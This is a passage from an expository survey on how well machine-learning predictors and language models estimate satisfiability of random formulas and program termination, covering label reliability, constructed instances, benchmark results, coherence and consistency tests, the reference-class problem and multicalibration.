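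The researchers instead counted the unsolved formulas as unsatisfiable. They had run a local-search solver five times on each, for up to ten hours per run, without finding a satisfying assignment. The solver had always taken less than a hundredth of that time on the 600-variable formulas it could solve. If any of the 117 unsolved formulas were satisfiable, it would therefore have to be over 100 times harder than the hardest one solved. When the larger solved formulas were ranked by runtime, each took less than 6.5 times as long as the one before it.

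This is good evidence but not a proof, partly because the 117 formulas are the ones that took the main solver longest, and so are not typical. The share of satisfiable formulas provides a rough check on the labels. It averaged 50.2% over the 21 sizes, with no trend and about as much variation as chance would produce. If 30 of the 117 were actually satisfiable, the recorded share at 600 variables would be three points too low, or about two standard errors, so the check could reveal dozens of wrong labels but not a handful.

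Ten wrong labels would change the measured accuracy at 600 variables by at most about one percentage point. For the 117 formulas, however, the score measures only agreement with the researchers' inference, so a predictor that correctly classified one of them as satisfiable would be counted as wrong.

Time limits can cause worse errors when the question is whether a program ever stops. In *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*, Alon and David (2022) generated 1,900 programs, ran each on many inputs, and labelled a program non-terminating if any run reached the time limit. One loop in their paper subtracts 2 from d while c is greater than d. On a machine whose integers wrap around, d eventually goes past the smallest possible integer and becomes a very large one, so the loop stops. With 64-bit integers and d starting near zero, this takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ iterations, or 146 years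 at a billion iterations per second. With any practical time limit, this method would wrongly label the loop non-terminating.

Trying inputs can also mislabel a program by missing the only one on which it runs forever. Even so, the better of Alon and David's two network designs had an AUROC of about 0.92 on 399 competition programs with independently known answers, so wrong labels in the training data cannot have hurt its performance much on those programs.

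### Extrapolating from smaller formulas

Xu and colleagues trained a forest only on 100-variable formulas, and at every size up to 600 variables it predicted satisfiability about as well as forests trained at that size. The relation between the features and satisfiability is therefore stable over the range that solvers can reach. This is decent evidence about formulas with 650 variables but much weaker evidence about those with 10,000, because effects too small to notice at 600 variables could dominate at larger sizes. Researchers have already drawn wrong conclusions about the width of the phase transition from small formulas.

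Extrapolating by size also does not help with the slowest formulas at a given size. A predictor could be 75% accurate on the formulas that solvers finish and no better than chance on the rest.

### Formulas with a built-in answer

Achlioptas, Daswaney and Papakonstantinou (2022), in *Arbitrarily Large Labelled Random Satisfiability Formulas for Machine Learning Training*, label formulas with 10,000 variables without solving them. They use at least five clauses per variable, well past the phase transition. They get unsatisfiable formulas by drawing clauses at random.

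The expected number of satisfying assignments, 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ, is not enough to justify this label, because it still grows with n at five clauses per variable. A more selective count works. Every satisfiable formula has a satisfying assignment in which changing any single false variable to true would make some clause false. (Start from any satisfying assignment and change false variables to true until no further change is possible.) With r clauses per variable, a given false variable is stuck in this way with probability about 1 − e^(−3r/7). The expected number of such assignments is then at most about

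[(7/8)^r × (2 − e^(−3r/7))]ⁿ.

For r = 5, the expression in brackets is 0.966, so a random formula with 10,000 variables is satisfiable with probability below 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

To get satisfiable formulas of the same size, the researchers choose a secret assignment and use only clauses that it makes true. If all such clauses were equally likely, the formula would give the secret away. The average clause would have 12/7 ≈ 1.71 true literals under the secret assignment instead of the usual 1.5, so each variable would tend to appear with the sign that makes its literal true. Achlioptas and colleagues therefore keep a clause with t true literals with probability q^t, for some q below 1. Of the seven ways to place the negations in a clause that the assignment satisfies, three give one true literal, three give two and one gives three. The average is 1.5 when

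(3q + 6q² + 3q³) / (3q + 3q² + q³) = 3/2,

which simplifies to q² + q = 1, so q ≈ 0.618.

They then gave statistics from short runs of WalkSAT to a small decision tree. When q was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, the tree distinguished the two kinds of formula with 99% accuracy. When q was 0.618, it was correct about half the time. NeuroSAT and the exchangeable network did no better than chance at any setting, even after retraining on these formulas.

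The tree's 99% result shows that it can detect how a formula was made, which is different from predicting satisfiability. Achlioptas and colleagues suggest that low values of q leave more clauses unsatisfied during the search. Satisfiable formulas from other sources need not behave this way. At q ≈ 0.618, the methods they tried no longer detect how a formula was made, and the tree can no longer predict the answer. They leave open whether any efficient method can distinguish the two kinds of formula at that value.

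Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that constructed instances with guaranteed labels can never cover a whole NP-hard problem, under a standard assumption. If a polynomial-time generator outputs formulas with correct labels, the random bits it used for each formula are a certificate for the label, because anyone can rerun the generator with the same bits and get the same output. Every unsatisfiable formula it produces therefore has a short certificate. But if NP ≠ coNP, as most researchers believe, no system of certificates is short for every unsatisfiable formula, so the generator can never produce some of them.

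The theorem does not apply to the random formulas of Achlioptas and colleagues, because their labels are only almost certain to be correct. Drawing clauses at random can produce any formula, including a satisfiable one that is labelled unsatisfiable. The theorem implies only that constructed instances are not as hard as the full problem, so they may still be hard.

Yehuda and colleagues also show how the way a dataset is constructed can inflate measured accuracy. They studied the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then made 99 variants of each pair using changes that preserve the answer. A network trained on this data was right 94.2% of the time on new pairs made in the same way. It was less accurate on two sets that a solver had labelled directly, and least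 accurate on the one with larger queries.

### Programs that may never stop

Termination is harder to settle than satisfiability because running a program can confirm that it stops, but no amount of running time can confirm that it never will. A solver could in principle settle any formula by trying every assignment.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether another program stops. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. D runs forever if p stops, and stops if p runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

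Programs of any given length have a longest finite runtime, and a program of that length that runs for longer will never stop. But no program can compute this limit for every length, because that would solve the halting problem. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (Calude and Stay, 2006) gives an example with eight programs. Two stop at step 1, four stop between steps 8 and 16, and two never stop. After five steps, six programs are still running, and one picked at random from them has a 4/6 probability of stopping. After 16 steps, the probability is zero because only the two that never stop are still running.

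Someone who has watched only the first five steps cannot work out the 4/6. If a share h of all programs eventually stop, and a share S(T) of those take longer than T steps, the probability that a program still running after T steps will stop is

hS(T) / [hS(T) + (1 − h)].

Running every program for T steps reveals only the denominator, the share still running. It does not reveal how many of those are slow and how many are endless. A long run is therefore evidence that a program never stops, but the strength of that evidence depends on an assumption about slow programs. (Capped solver runs raise a similar difficulty, except that those solvers would eventually finish.)

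Calude and Stay prove that one can compute a time T after which the probability of stopping is below any chosen level. They assume a probability distribution over runtimes, and their bound is the probability that this distribution gives to times from T onwards. In their main example, a runtime of t has a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−t), so the probability of stopping is below one in a million after 20 steps plus a constant. A program that counts to a million and stops would probably still be running at that point. The theorem describes the assumed distribution rather than the share of actual programs that stop late.

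Another of their results does not need that assumption. If a program of N bits stops after t steps, adding an instruction to count the steps gives a short program that outputs t. A program still running after a constant times 2^(2N) steps can therefore stop only at a time that has a short description, and such times are rare because most large numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. Their rarity is little evidence about whether the program will stop. There are at most 2^N programs of N bits and each stops at most once, so their stopping times would be rare among all numbers even if half of the programs still running eventually stopped.

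The waiting times are also impractically long. Calude and Stay mention a 7,780-bit program that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and its threshold would be more than 2^15,560 steps.

### Language models on termination problems

Language models can predict termination about as well as the best dedicated tools on programs with known answers. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. About 66% of the programs stop on every input.

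A correct answer of "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct answer of "does not terminate" earns 1 point if the model also describes an infinite run that a checking program accepts, and a wrong one loses 16. "Unknown" scores zero. A model should therefore answer "terminates" only if the probability p it assigns to termination satisfies 2p − 32(1 − p) > 0, which means p must exceed about 94%.

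The table gives total scores, weighted by category. For the last column, the researchers drew ten answers from the model and counted the result as "unknown" if the answers differed.

| Model or tool | Single answer | Ten answers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 |
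| Qwen3 32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum is 4,079. Requiring agreement helped GPT-4o most, then Qwen3, which suggests that they gave many of their wrong answers inconsistently. The comparison with the tools is rough because the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program and the models ran on different hardware.

When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program might not stop, it described a valid infinite run only 41% of the time. It needed no proof to earn points for "terminates". The programs it wrongly judged to terminate were, on average, about three times as long as those it correctly judged to terminate. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other four models from 2025, so newer ones probably do better. But every program in the competition has a known answer, so even a perfect score would not show how often a model is right about programs that nobody has settled.

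### Learned functions that prove termination

A ranking function assigns each state of a program a number that never falls below zero and drops by at least a fixed positive amount on every pass through a loop. If the number starts at 5 and drops by 1 each time, the loop can run at most five times. A ranking function therefore proves that the loop stops.

Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, train a small neural network f to be a ranking function. They run the program on random inputs and record its variables at the start of each pass. For two consecutive records s and s′, the training penalty is

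max(f(s′) − f(s) + δ, 0),

which is zero if f drops by at least δ. The network's design keeps its output from going below zero. A logic solver then checks whether f drops by δ on every possible pass, including those that never occurred in the sample. If the check fails, the result is inconclusive, because another function might still work.

One of their examples is a loop that adds 1 to x for as long as x is less than y or less than z. A network with two neurons learns the function

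max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0).

On each pass, at least one of the two terms drops by 1 and neither rises. If x, y and z start at 5, −3 and 10, the values are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

With seven neurons, the method proved termination for 77% of 110 standard test programs, compared with 89% for AProVE. The researchers also wrote 14 programs with conditions that existing tools handle badly. The method proved termination for 93% of these, compared with 21% for AProVE.

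The method can fail when the sampled runs are unrepresentative. One loop replaces x with −2x + 10 while x is positive, and it runs more than once only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4. A network may fit the sampled runs but be wrong about these four values. Such a network fails the check, so the poor sample does not lead to a false conclusion. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes a related method that uses the counterexample from a failed check to retrain the network.

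Language models can also propose ranking functions. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model adds a candidate function to the program's code, along with statements that must hold if the function is valid. The system, RAINFALL, checks that the model has not changed what the program does, that no required statement is missing, and that the statements hold on every run. If a check fails, the model receives the error or counterexample and tries again. Using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, compared with 311 for PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 competition.

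The researchers already knew that all 358 programs terminate, but the checks do not use that knowledge, so the same procedure could settle a program whose behaviour nobody knows. It could not settle every such program, because although every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, no method can find and verify one in every case. The 93% success rate does not carry over to unsettled programs, many of which are unsettled because existing tools failed on them. In one collection of 170 programs, RAINFALL proved termination for four on which all four conventional tools had failed.

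## Are a predictor's answers consistent with one another?

Satisfiability networks and language models often give answers to related questions that cannot all be right, even when each set of answers looks accurate or well calibrated by itself. Researchers can detect these contradictions without knowing any of the true answers, so they can also test predictors on unsolved problems.

Under probability theory, a predictor's credences should be coherent with one another as well as calibrated against outcomes. A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible worlds could produce all of them. For example, credences of 0.7 in "this program prints an even number" and 0.6 in "it prints an odd number" are incoherent because they add up to 1.3.

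### Two tests for satisfiability

Any assignment that satisfies a formula F also satisfies F with a clause removed. A consistent predictor must therefore give the shorter formula at least as high a probability of being satisfiable as it gives F.

A second test comes from fixing one variable, x. To set x to true, delete every clause that contains x and delete ¬x from the other clauses. In (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂ ∨ v₄) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₃ ∨ v₄), setting v₁ to true leaves ¬v₃ ∨ v₄, and setting it to false leaves ¬v₂ ∨ v₄. F is satisfiable exactly when at least one of these two branches is. Let p be the credence for F, and a and b the credences for its branches. The probability that at least one branch is satisfiable is a + b minus the probability that both are, so

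max(a, b) ≤ p ≤ a + b.

A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every formula passes both tests, so passing them is not evidence of accuracy.

### A guaranteed loss

Suppose a predictor outputs 0.5 for F and 0.2 for each branch, which breaks the upper limit of 0.4. Its owner will buy or sell tickets at these prices, and each ticket pays $1 if its formula is satisfiable. A trader sells the owner a ticket on F for $0.50 and buys a ticket on each branch for $0.20. The owner has now paid $0.10 more than they received.

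| Satisfiable branches | Owner receives on F | Owner pays on the branches | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| One | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Both | $1 | $2 | −$1.10 |

The owner loses at least $0.10 in every case. In the first section's example, only someone who had worked through the sequence from 27 could be certain of the loss on "even". Here, the trader needs to know only how F and its branches are related, not whether any of them is satisfiable.

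*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit a trader can guarantee, divided by the total face value of the tickets traded. In this example, it is 0.10/3, or about 0.033. Lowering the credence for F by this amount and raising the other two by the same amount makes the credences coherent, and no smaller equal change does.

### Calibrated but incoherent

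In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) proves that if a predictor is calibrated on each of several related questions, its average answers to them are coherent, though its answers in individual cases need not be. In one of Kato's examples, a predictor outputs 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, but always outputs ½ for the probability that it does not happen. If the event happens half the time, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But in each case the two answers add up to either 1½ or ½, whereas coherent probabilities would add up to 1.

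A satisfiability classifier's answers can also be inconsistent on average, because it may be calibrated only on formulas like those it trained on, and fixing a variable produces a different kind of formula. At the phase transition of random 3-SAT, a variable appears in about 13 clauses. Fixing it removes about half of them and shortens the rest to two literals, while every clause in the training formulas has three. The proportion of satisfiable formulas also changes. If half of the original formulas are satisfiable, between 25% and 50% of the formulas produced by fixing a variable are too, depending on how many variables are frozen (take the same value in every satisfying assignment).

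A classifier that treated two-literal clauses as a strong sign of unsatisfiability might output an average of 0.2 for the branches and 0.5 for the original formulas. The true shares of satisfiable formulas must obey the same inequality as the credences, so these averages would prove, without running a solver, that the classifier is miscalibrated somewhere. Kato used relations of this kind to test four predictors on two text-classification datasets. All seven final tests proved some miscalibration, with lower bounds on its size ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. A lower bound of zero would not have shown that a predictor was calibrated.

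### Changes that should not affect the answer

Some consistency comes from a network's design. NeuroSAT and the exchangeable network both give the same output when clauses are reordered or variables are renamed. The exchangeable network also gives the same output if every clause appears twice, because it uses only averages. NeuroSAT adds up messages, so doubling the clauses can change its output.

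These designs do not enforce most other logical relations. For example, adding clauses that follow from a formula's existing ones should not change the predicted answer, but when Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with such clauses, it did no better than chance on formulas without them.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues searched for small edits that mislead NeuroSAT but provably leave the correct answer unchanged (*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, 2021). For unsatisfiable formulas, they deleted up to 5% of the literals or added clauses. Both changes make a formula harder to satisfy, so NeuroSAT's credence that it is satisfiable should never rise. But deleting literals misled the network in about 30% of cases.

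Adding and removing literals in satisfiable formulas, while keeping every clause true under a known satisfying assignment, lowered the predictor's accuracy on them. Changing 0.2% of the literals, or about two in a 40-variable formula, was enough to push it below 50%. These mistakes do not necessarily make the credences incoherent under the two tests, because seeing that the edited formula is still satisfiable may require knowing the assignment.

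Random edits did much less harm than edits chosen to mislead the network. On formulas with 10 to 40 variables, random edits reduced overall accuracy from 89% to 86%, while misleading edits reduced it to 50%. Extra training on misleading edits raised accuracy under such edits only to 54%.

### Removing clauses one at a time

Cameron and colleagues tried the clause-removal test on their exchangeable network. They took a random formula that the network predicted to be unsatisfiable and removed randomly chosen clauses one at a time. They repeated this process 20 times from the same formula. At each step, they recorded the 64 numbers from which the network computes its prediction. On average, these numbers moved from the region typical of unsatisfiable formulas to the region typical of satisfiable ones, and the predicted probability of satisfiability rose.

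This is the right direction, but it is an average for one formula. The test requires that no single removal lower the probability, and Cameron and colleagues did not report how often a removal did.

A predictor that relies on the imbalance between positive and negated literals could be right on average as clauses are randomly removed, but wrong at some steps. Imbalance is a sign of satisfiability, and random removals tend to increase it because they leave each variable with fewer occurrences. But if a variable appears seven times positive and six times negated, removing a clause in which it is positive leaves six of each. The predictor might then lower its predicted probability of satisfiability, although removing a clause can only make the formula easier to satisfy.

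### Equivalent programs

Two programs that do the same thing should get the same predicted output. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested this by rewriting the Python functions in CRUXEval in two ways. The first changed the code's structure, for example by turning "for" loops into "while" loops or inserting code that never affects the result. The second gave variables and other identifiers random names, drawn mostly from those common in 50 large Python projects. The researchers ran the rewritten programs on the original inputs to confirm that the outputs were the same, then asked 14 models to state each output without explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for six of the models.

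| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points after renaming, so its answer must have changed on at least 23% of the programs. For any of the models, the share of changed answers could be larger than the drop in accuracy, because a model can keep the same score while getting different programs right.

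GPT-5.2's 99% accuracy may be misleading. When Spiess and colleagues changed the instructions to mention data types and error messages, its accuracy on the original programs and inputs fell to 76%. With the original instructions but new inputs, it was 80%. One plausible explanation is that the model had memorised much of this public benchmark and that its accuracy on unfamiliar programs of this kind is below 80%.

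### Consistency checks on chess engines and forecasters

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed tests of this kind for models whose answers people cannot grade. One of the tests uses chess positions, and it also concerns logical facts because the rules of chess determine a position's result under perfect play. Rotating or mirroring the board cannot change that result if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

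Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). On 200,000 random positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Depending on the chess test, eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

The same researchers asked GPT-4 for forecasts of real events. In 11% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Telling the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 3%, but the share of cases in which it gave very different probabilities for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17%.

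Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasters against ten consistency rules, including general forms of the two satisfiability tests. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as serious as giving an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the rule for "A or B" 48% of the time. It failed the rule that a statement cannot be more probable than its consequences 18% of the time on one dataset and 27% on the other. Forecasters that did well on a rule for conditional probabilities also tended to have good Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 in the two datasets. For the "or" rule, the correlations were only 0.14 and −0.24, so that rule was a poor guide to accuracy.

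Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models related questions about stock returns. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar of tickets, a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. When they asked the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return at once instead of separately, nearly all of its incoherence disappeared.

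Improving a model's calibration does not necessarily make its answers more consistent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared models' confidence on two-step questions with their confidence on the second step alone. When confidence was measured by agreement among 16 sampled answers, a Qwen model was more confident about the whole question than about its easier part 31% of the time. Common methods that reduced calibration error left these inconsistencies unchanged.

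### Full coherence would require a solver

An efficient predictor probably cannot be fully coherent, because passing the second satisfiability test on every formula would make it a perfect solver. Fixing the variables of a formula F one at a time eventually leaves formulas with no variables. These are trivially true or false, so a predictor can easily give them the correct credence of 1 or 0. To pass the test, it must then give any formula above them a credence of 0 if both branches have credence 0, and 1 if either branch has credence 1. The only credence for F that passes is therefore the correct answer, and a predictor that outputs 0.5 for F must fail the test at F or at a formula below it.

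Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, cites the result that checking a large set of credences for coherence is NP-complete, but points out that for any fixed k, one can check all the relevant groups of up to k statements in polynomial time. The two satisfiability tests need groups of only two and three statements. Dragonevskiy also notes that Garrabrant and colleagues, in their theory of logical induction, instead require only that no trader working in polynomial time can exploit the credences.

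A predictor that fails the test somewhere may still be nearly coherent at each step. Suppose it gives a satisfiable formula with 600 variables a credence of 0.5. Fixing the variables one by one to match a satisfying assignment must eventually raise the credence to 1. If this rise of 0.5 were spread evenly over the 600 steps, each step would violate the test by less than 0.001.

Repairing a local violation also improves accuracy as measured by the Brier penalty. Dragonevskiy shows that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent set lowers their total penalty in every possible world. In the betting example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.467 for F and 0.233 for each branch.

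| Satisfiable branches | Total penalty before | Total penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.330 | 0.327 |
| One | 0.930 | 0.927 |
| Both | 1.530 | 1.460 |

The guarantee applies only to the total. If F is satisfiable, 0.467 is a slightly worse forecast for F than 0.5 was.

Training for coherence has had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its performance on other rules. Dragonevskiy trained small language models to avoid guaranteed losses to a trader. The losses on negated statements fell about a hundredfold, but in half of the runs the models gave uninformative answers, which are easy to keep coherent. Adding a penalty for miscalibration prevented this. A satisfiability network would need a similar safeguard, but its training examples would be easy to produce, because comparing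 its outputs for a formula and its branches does not require a solver.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made forecasts of real events both more coherent and more accurate. They generated related questions for each original question, had GPT-5.1 answer all of them separately, and trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities after reading the reasoning behind each answer. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Adjusting the forecasts to be coherent without using the reasoning removed all the measured inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from judging which of the conflicting forecasts has better evidence.

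## Does a probability that is right on average fit a single fact?

A probability can be right on average over many formulas without being the only reasonable credence for any one of them, because every formula belongs to many groups and the share of satisfiable formulas differs from group to group. Several theories narrow the choice of credence by requiring a predictor to do well on many groups at once, but their guarantees apply to populations or sequences, not single facts.

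Take one random 3-SAT formula with 600 variables, drawn at the phase transition. Four methods might give four different credences that it is satisfiable. (The network's output here is an invented figure.)

| Method | Credence | Group with that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | All formulas from the same generator |
| Three-leaf tree | 0.65 | Formulas with above-average variation in slack |
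| Neural network | 0.3 | Formulas for which the network outputs 0.3 |
| Search that finds a satisfying assignment | Nearly 1 | Formulas with a checked assignment |

The last credence is below 1 only because the checking program might have a bug. The other three can all be calibrated even though they disagree. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 formulas are satisfiable. The tree puts 500 formulas in its first leaf, of which 325 are satisfiable, and the network outputs 0.3 for 400 formulas, of which 120 are satisfiable. If 100 formulas are in both groups, any number of those 100, from none to all, could be satisfiable without changing either total. This formula is in both groups, and the two frequencies don't determine what fraction of such formulas are satisfiable.

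### The reference-class problem

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A reference class is the group whose frequency one takes as the probability for a member. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects definitions of probability as frequency and also every version of the other main interpretations that gives real guidance about what to believe.

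Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout, so there are no data on other people who belong to both groups. The probability that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is grouped with all spectators, former Boy Scouts or Canadians.

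If the counts include Alfred, however, he must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so at least one of them was in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Anyone who answers 67% is uncertain about something that follows from what they know.

A predictor can also depend on the choice of population. The three-leaf tree of Xu and colleagues compares each feature with its average over a sample of formulas, so its prediction for a given formula can change with the sample. Xu and colleagues think the averages for uniform random 3-SAT could probably be derived mathematically, without a sample, but those averages would still describe only that distribution.

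### Only populations have probabilities

One response is that a single formula has no probability of being satisfiable. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the limiting frequency in a long sequence, said the same of all single events. On this view, 0.65 and 0.3 describe two groups of formulas, not the formula in question.

Hájek offers a milder version, in which every probability is relative to a condition. The formula has probability 0.65 given its slack variation and 0.3 given the network's output. These no longer conflict, just as a town can be 5 km from one place and 9 km from another. But Hájek concedes that this leaves open which condition should guide one's beliefs. Someone with a day of computer time may have to choose between looking for a satisfying assignment and trying to prove that none exists, and the better choice depends on which probability they use.

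One could instead choose a rule for all such decisions and compare average results, as the Brier score does. This is a good way to choose between predictors, but it still depends on the population, because the best rule for one generator's formulas may be poor for another's.

### The narrowest group with enough data

Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. Narrow groups are preferable because splitting a group, when the frequency in each part is known, lowers the average Brier score by the variance of those frequencies, so the score can't get worse.

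As the groups get narrower, each soon has too little data. Ten yes-or-no features divide formulas into 1,024 groups, so a sample of 1,000 formulas has about one per group. More solved formulas would help, but there is no natural point at which to stop dividing. The narrowest group contains only the formula itself, so its frequency of satisfiability is 0 or 1. Wesley Salmon proposed using groups whose frequency no further division would change. The formulas in such a group must be all satisfiable or all unsatisfiable, so sorting formulas into these groups amounts to solving them.

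*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives an example in which each narrowing takes only a little arithmetic. A friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers a bet at ten to one that the number is not prime. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, which gives a probability of 6% here. Checking that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 multiplies this by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, raising it to about 24%, which makes the bet attractive at those odds. (Kosoy rounds the 6% first and gets 22%.)

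One can carry on in the same way, multiplying by p/(p − 1) for each prime p that does not divide the number.

| Prime divisors ruled out | Probability that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 24% |
| All up to 13 | 33% |
| All up to 269 | Just over 60% |

The next prime is 271, and 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099. The probability therefore rises through 57 divisions and falls to zero at the 58th. Each figure in the table is about right for its group. For example, just over 60% of numbers this size with no prime factor up to 269 are prime. But for this number, the forecast after 57 divisions was further from the truth than the forecast after three. Extra work improves forecasts on average, but it can make the forecast for a particular number worse.

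These figures also assume that the number is typical for its size, which is plausible for a licence plate. If the friend had multiplied two large primes to get the number as a trick, all the figures would be far too high.

### Every group that an efficient test can find

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed requiring calibration on many groups at once instead of choosing one group. They call a predictor multicalibrated for a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is approximately calibrated within each of them. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every formula is calibrated overall, but it is not multicalibrated if the collection includes the formulas with above-average slack variation.

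Only a solver could be right on average for every possible group, because the satisfiable formulas are a group, and every member would need an output of 1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups whose members a limited computation can identify. They defend this with the example of a city where the forecast is an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor complains that the forecast was too pessimistic about the two sunny days, which is unfair because nobody could have picked out those days in advance. Likewise, the fact that some formulas with an output of 0.3 were satisfiable counts against a network only if a quick test could have picked them out.

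Repeated correction can make any predictor multicalibrated. Each correction takes a group, perhaps defined partly by the predictor's own outputs, in which the average output differs from the frequency by a gap g, and shifts the outputs in that group by g to close the gap. If the group makes up a share μ of the population, the Brier score falls by μg². In the earlier example, suppose solving the 100 formulas that belong to both groups shows that 60 are satisfiable. Raising the network's output for them from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers its overall Brier score by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. Because the score cannot go below zero, the corrections must eventually end.

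The resulting predictor is at least as accurate as the original. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that a fairly small predictor of this kind always exists. If a circuit of size s can test membership of each group, and each group makes up at least a share γ of the population, then a circuit of size proportional to s/(α⁴γ) can be calibrated to within α on every group. This bound does not depend on how hard the underlying question is. But when the collection of groups is very large, it can be difficult to find one that needs correcting.

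Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, express a similar idea as a test. Keep the formulas, but replace each true answer with a biased coin toss. For example, a formula with an output of 0.3 gets the label "satisfiable" with probability 30%. The predictor passes a test A if A accepts the real labels and the simulated ones almost equally often:

|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε,

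where x is a random formula, y its true label and ỹ its simulated one. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests if it passes all of them.

This requirement is harder to meet when the tests have more access to the predictor. If they can use its output for x, the requirement is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Stricter versions let the tests query the predictor about other formulas or inspect its code. Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor may then need far more computation than the tests it has to pass, assuming that counting groups of mutually linked nodes in a graph is as hard as it seems.

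The definition works even when every answer is fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half of the answers are certain to be yes and half no, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. A predictor that outputs ½ for everything then passes every efficient test. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, the formulas that hide one are an example. The ½ describes what an efficient observer can find out about these formulas. The predictor is still off by ½ on every formula, and Dwork and colleagues point out that passing the tests does not mean a predictor is close to the truth.

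### When two predictors disagree

Two predictors can be multicalibrated for the same groups and still disagree. Roth and Tolbert describe how to use the disagreement to improve them. Over the formulas for which one predictor's output is more than ε higher than the other's, the two average outputs also differ by more than ε, so they cannot both be within ε/2 of the true frequency. Solving a sample of these formulas shows which predictor is wrong, and one can then correct it as before.

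Repeating this eventually makes the two predictors nearly agree on almost all cases. Suppose both start with a Brier score of at most 0.1 and must end up agreeing to within 0.05 on 95% of cases. Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 solved cases, for 95% confidence in the result. Solving that many 600-variable formulas at the median of ten hours each would take nearly 40 years of processor time, which a large computing cluster could complete in a few weeks.

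This is a strong answer to the worry that calibrated predictors could disagree about everything, but it does not settle any particular case, because a given formula may be among the 5% on which the predictors still differ. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for individual predictions.

### The best estimate in polynomial time

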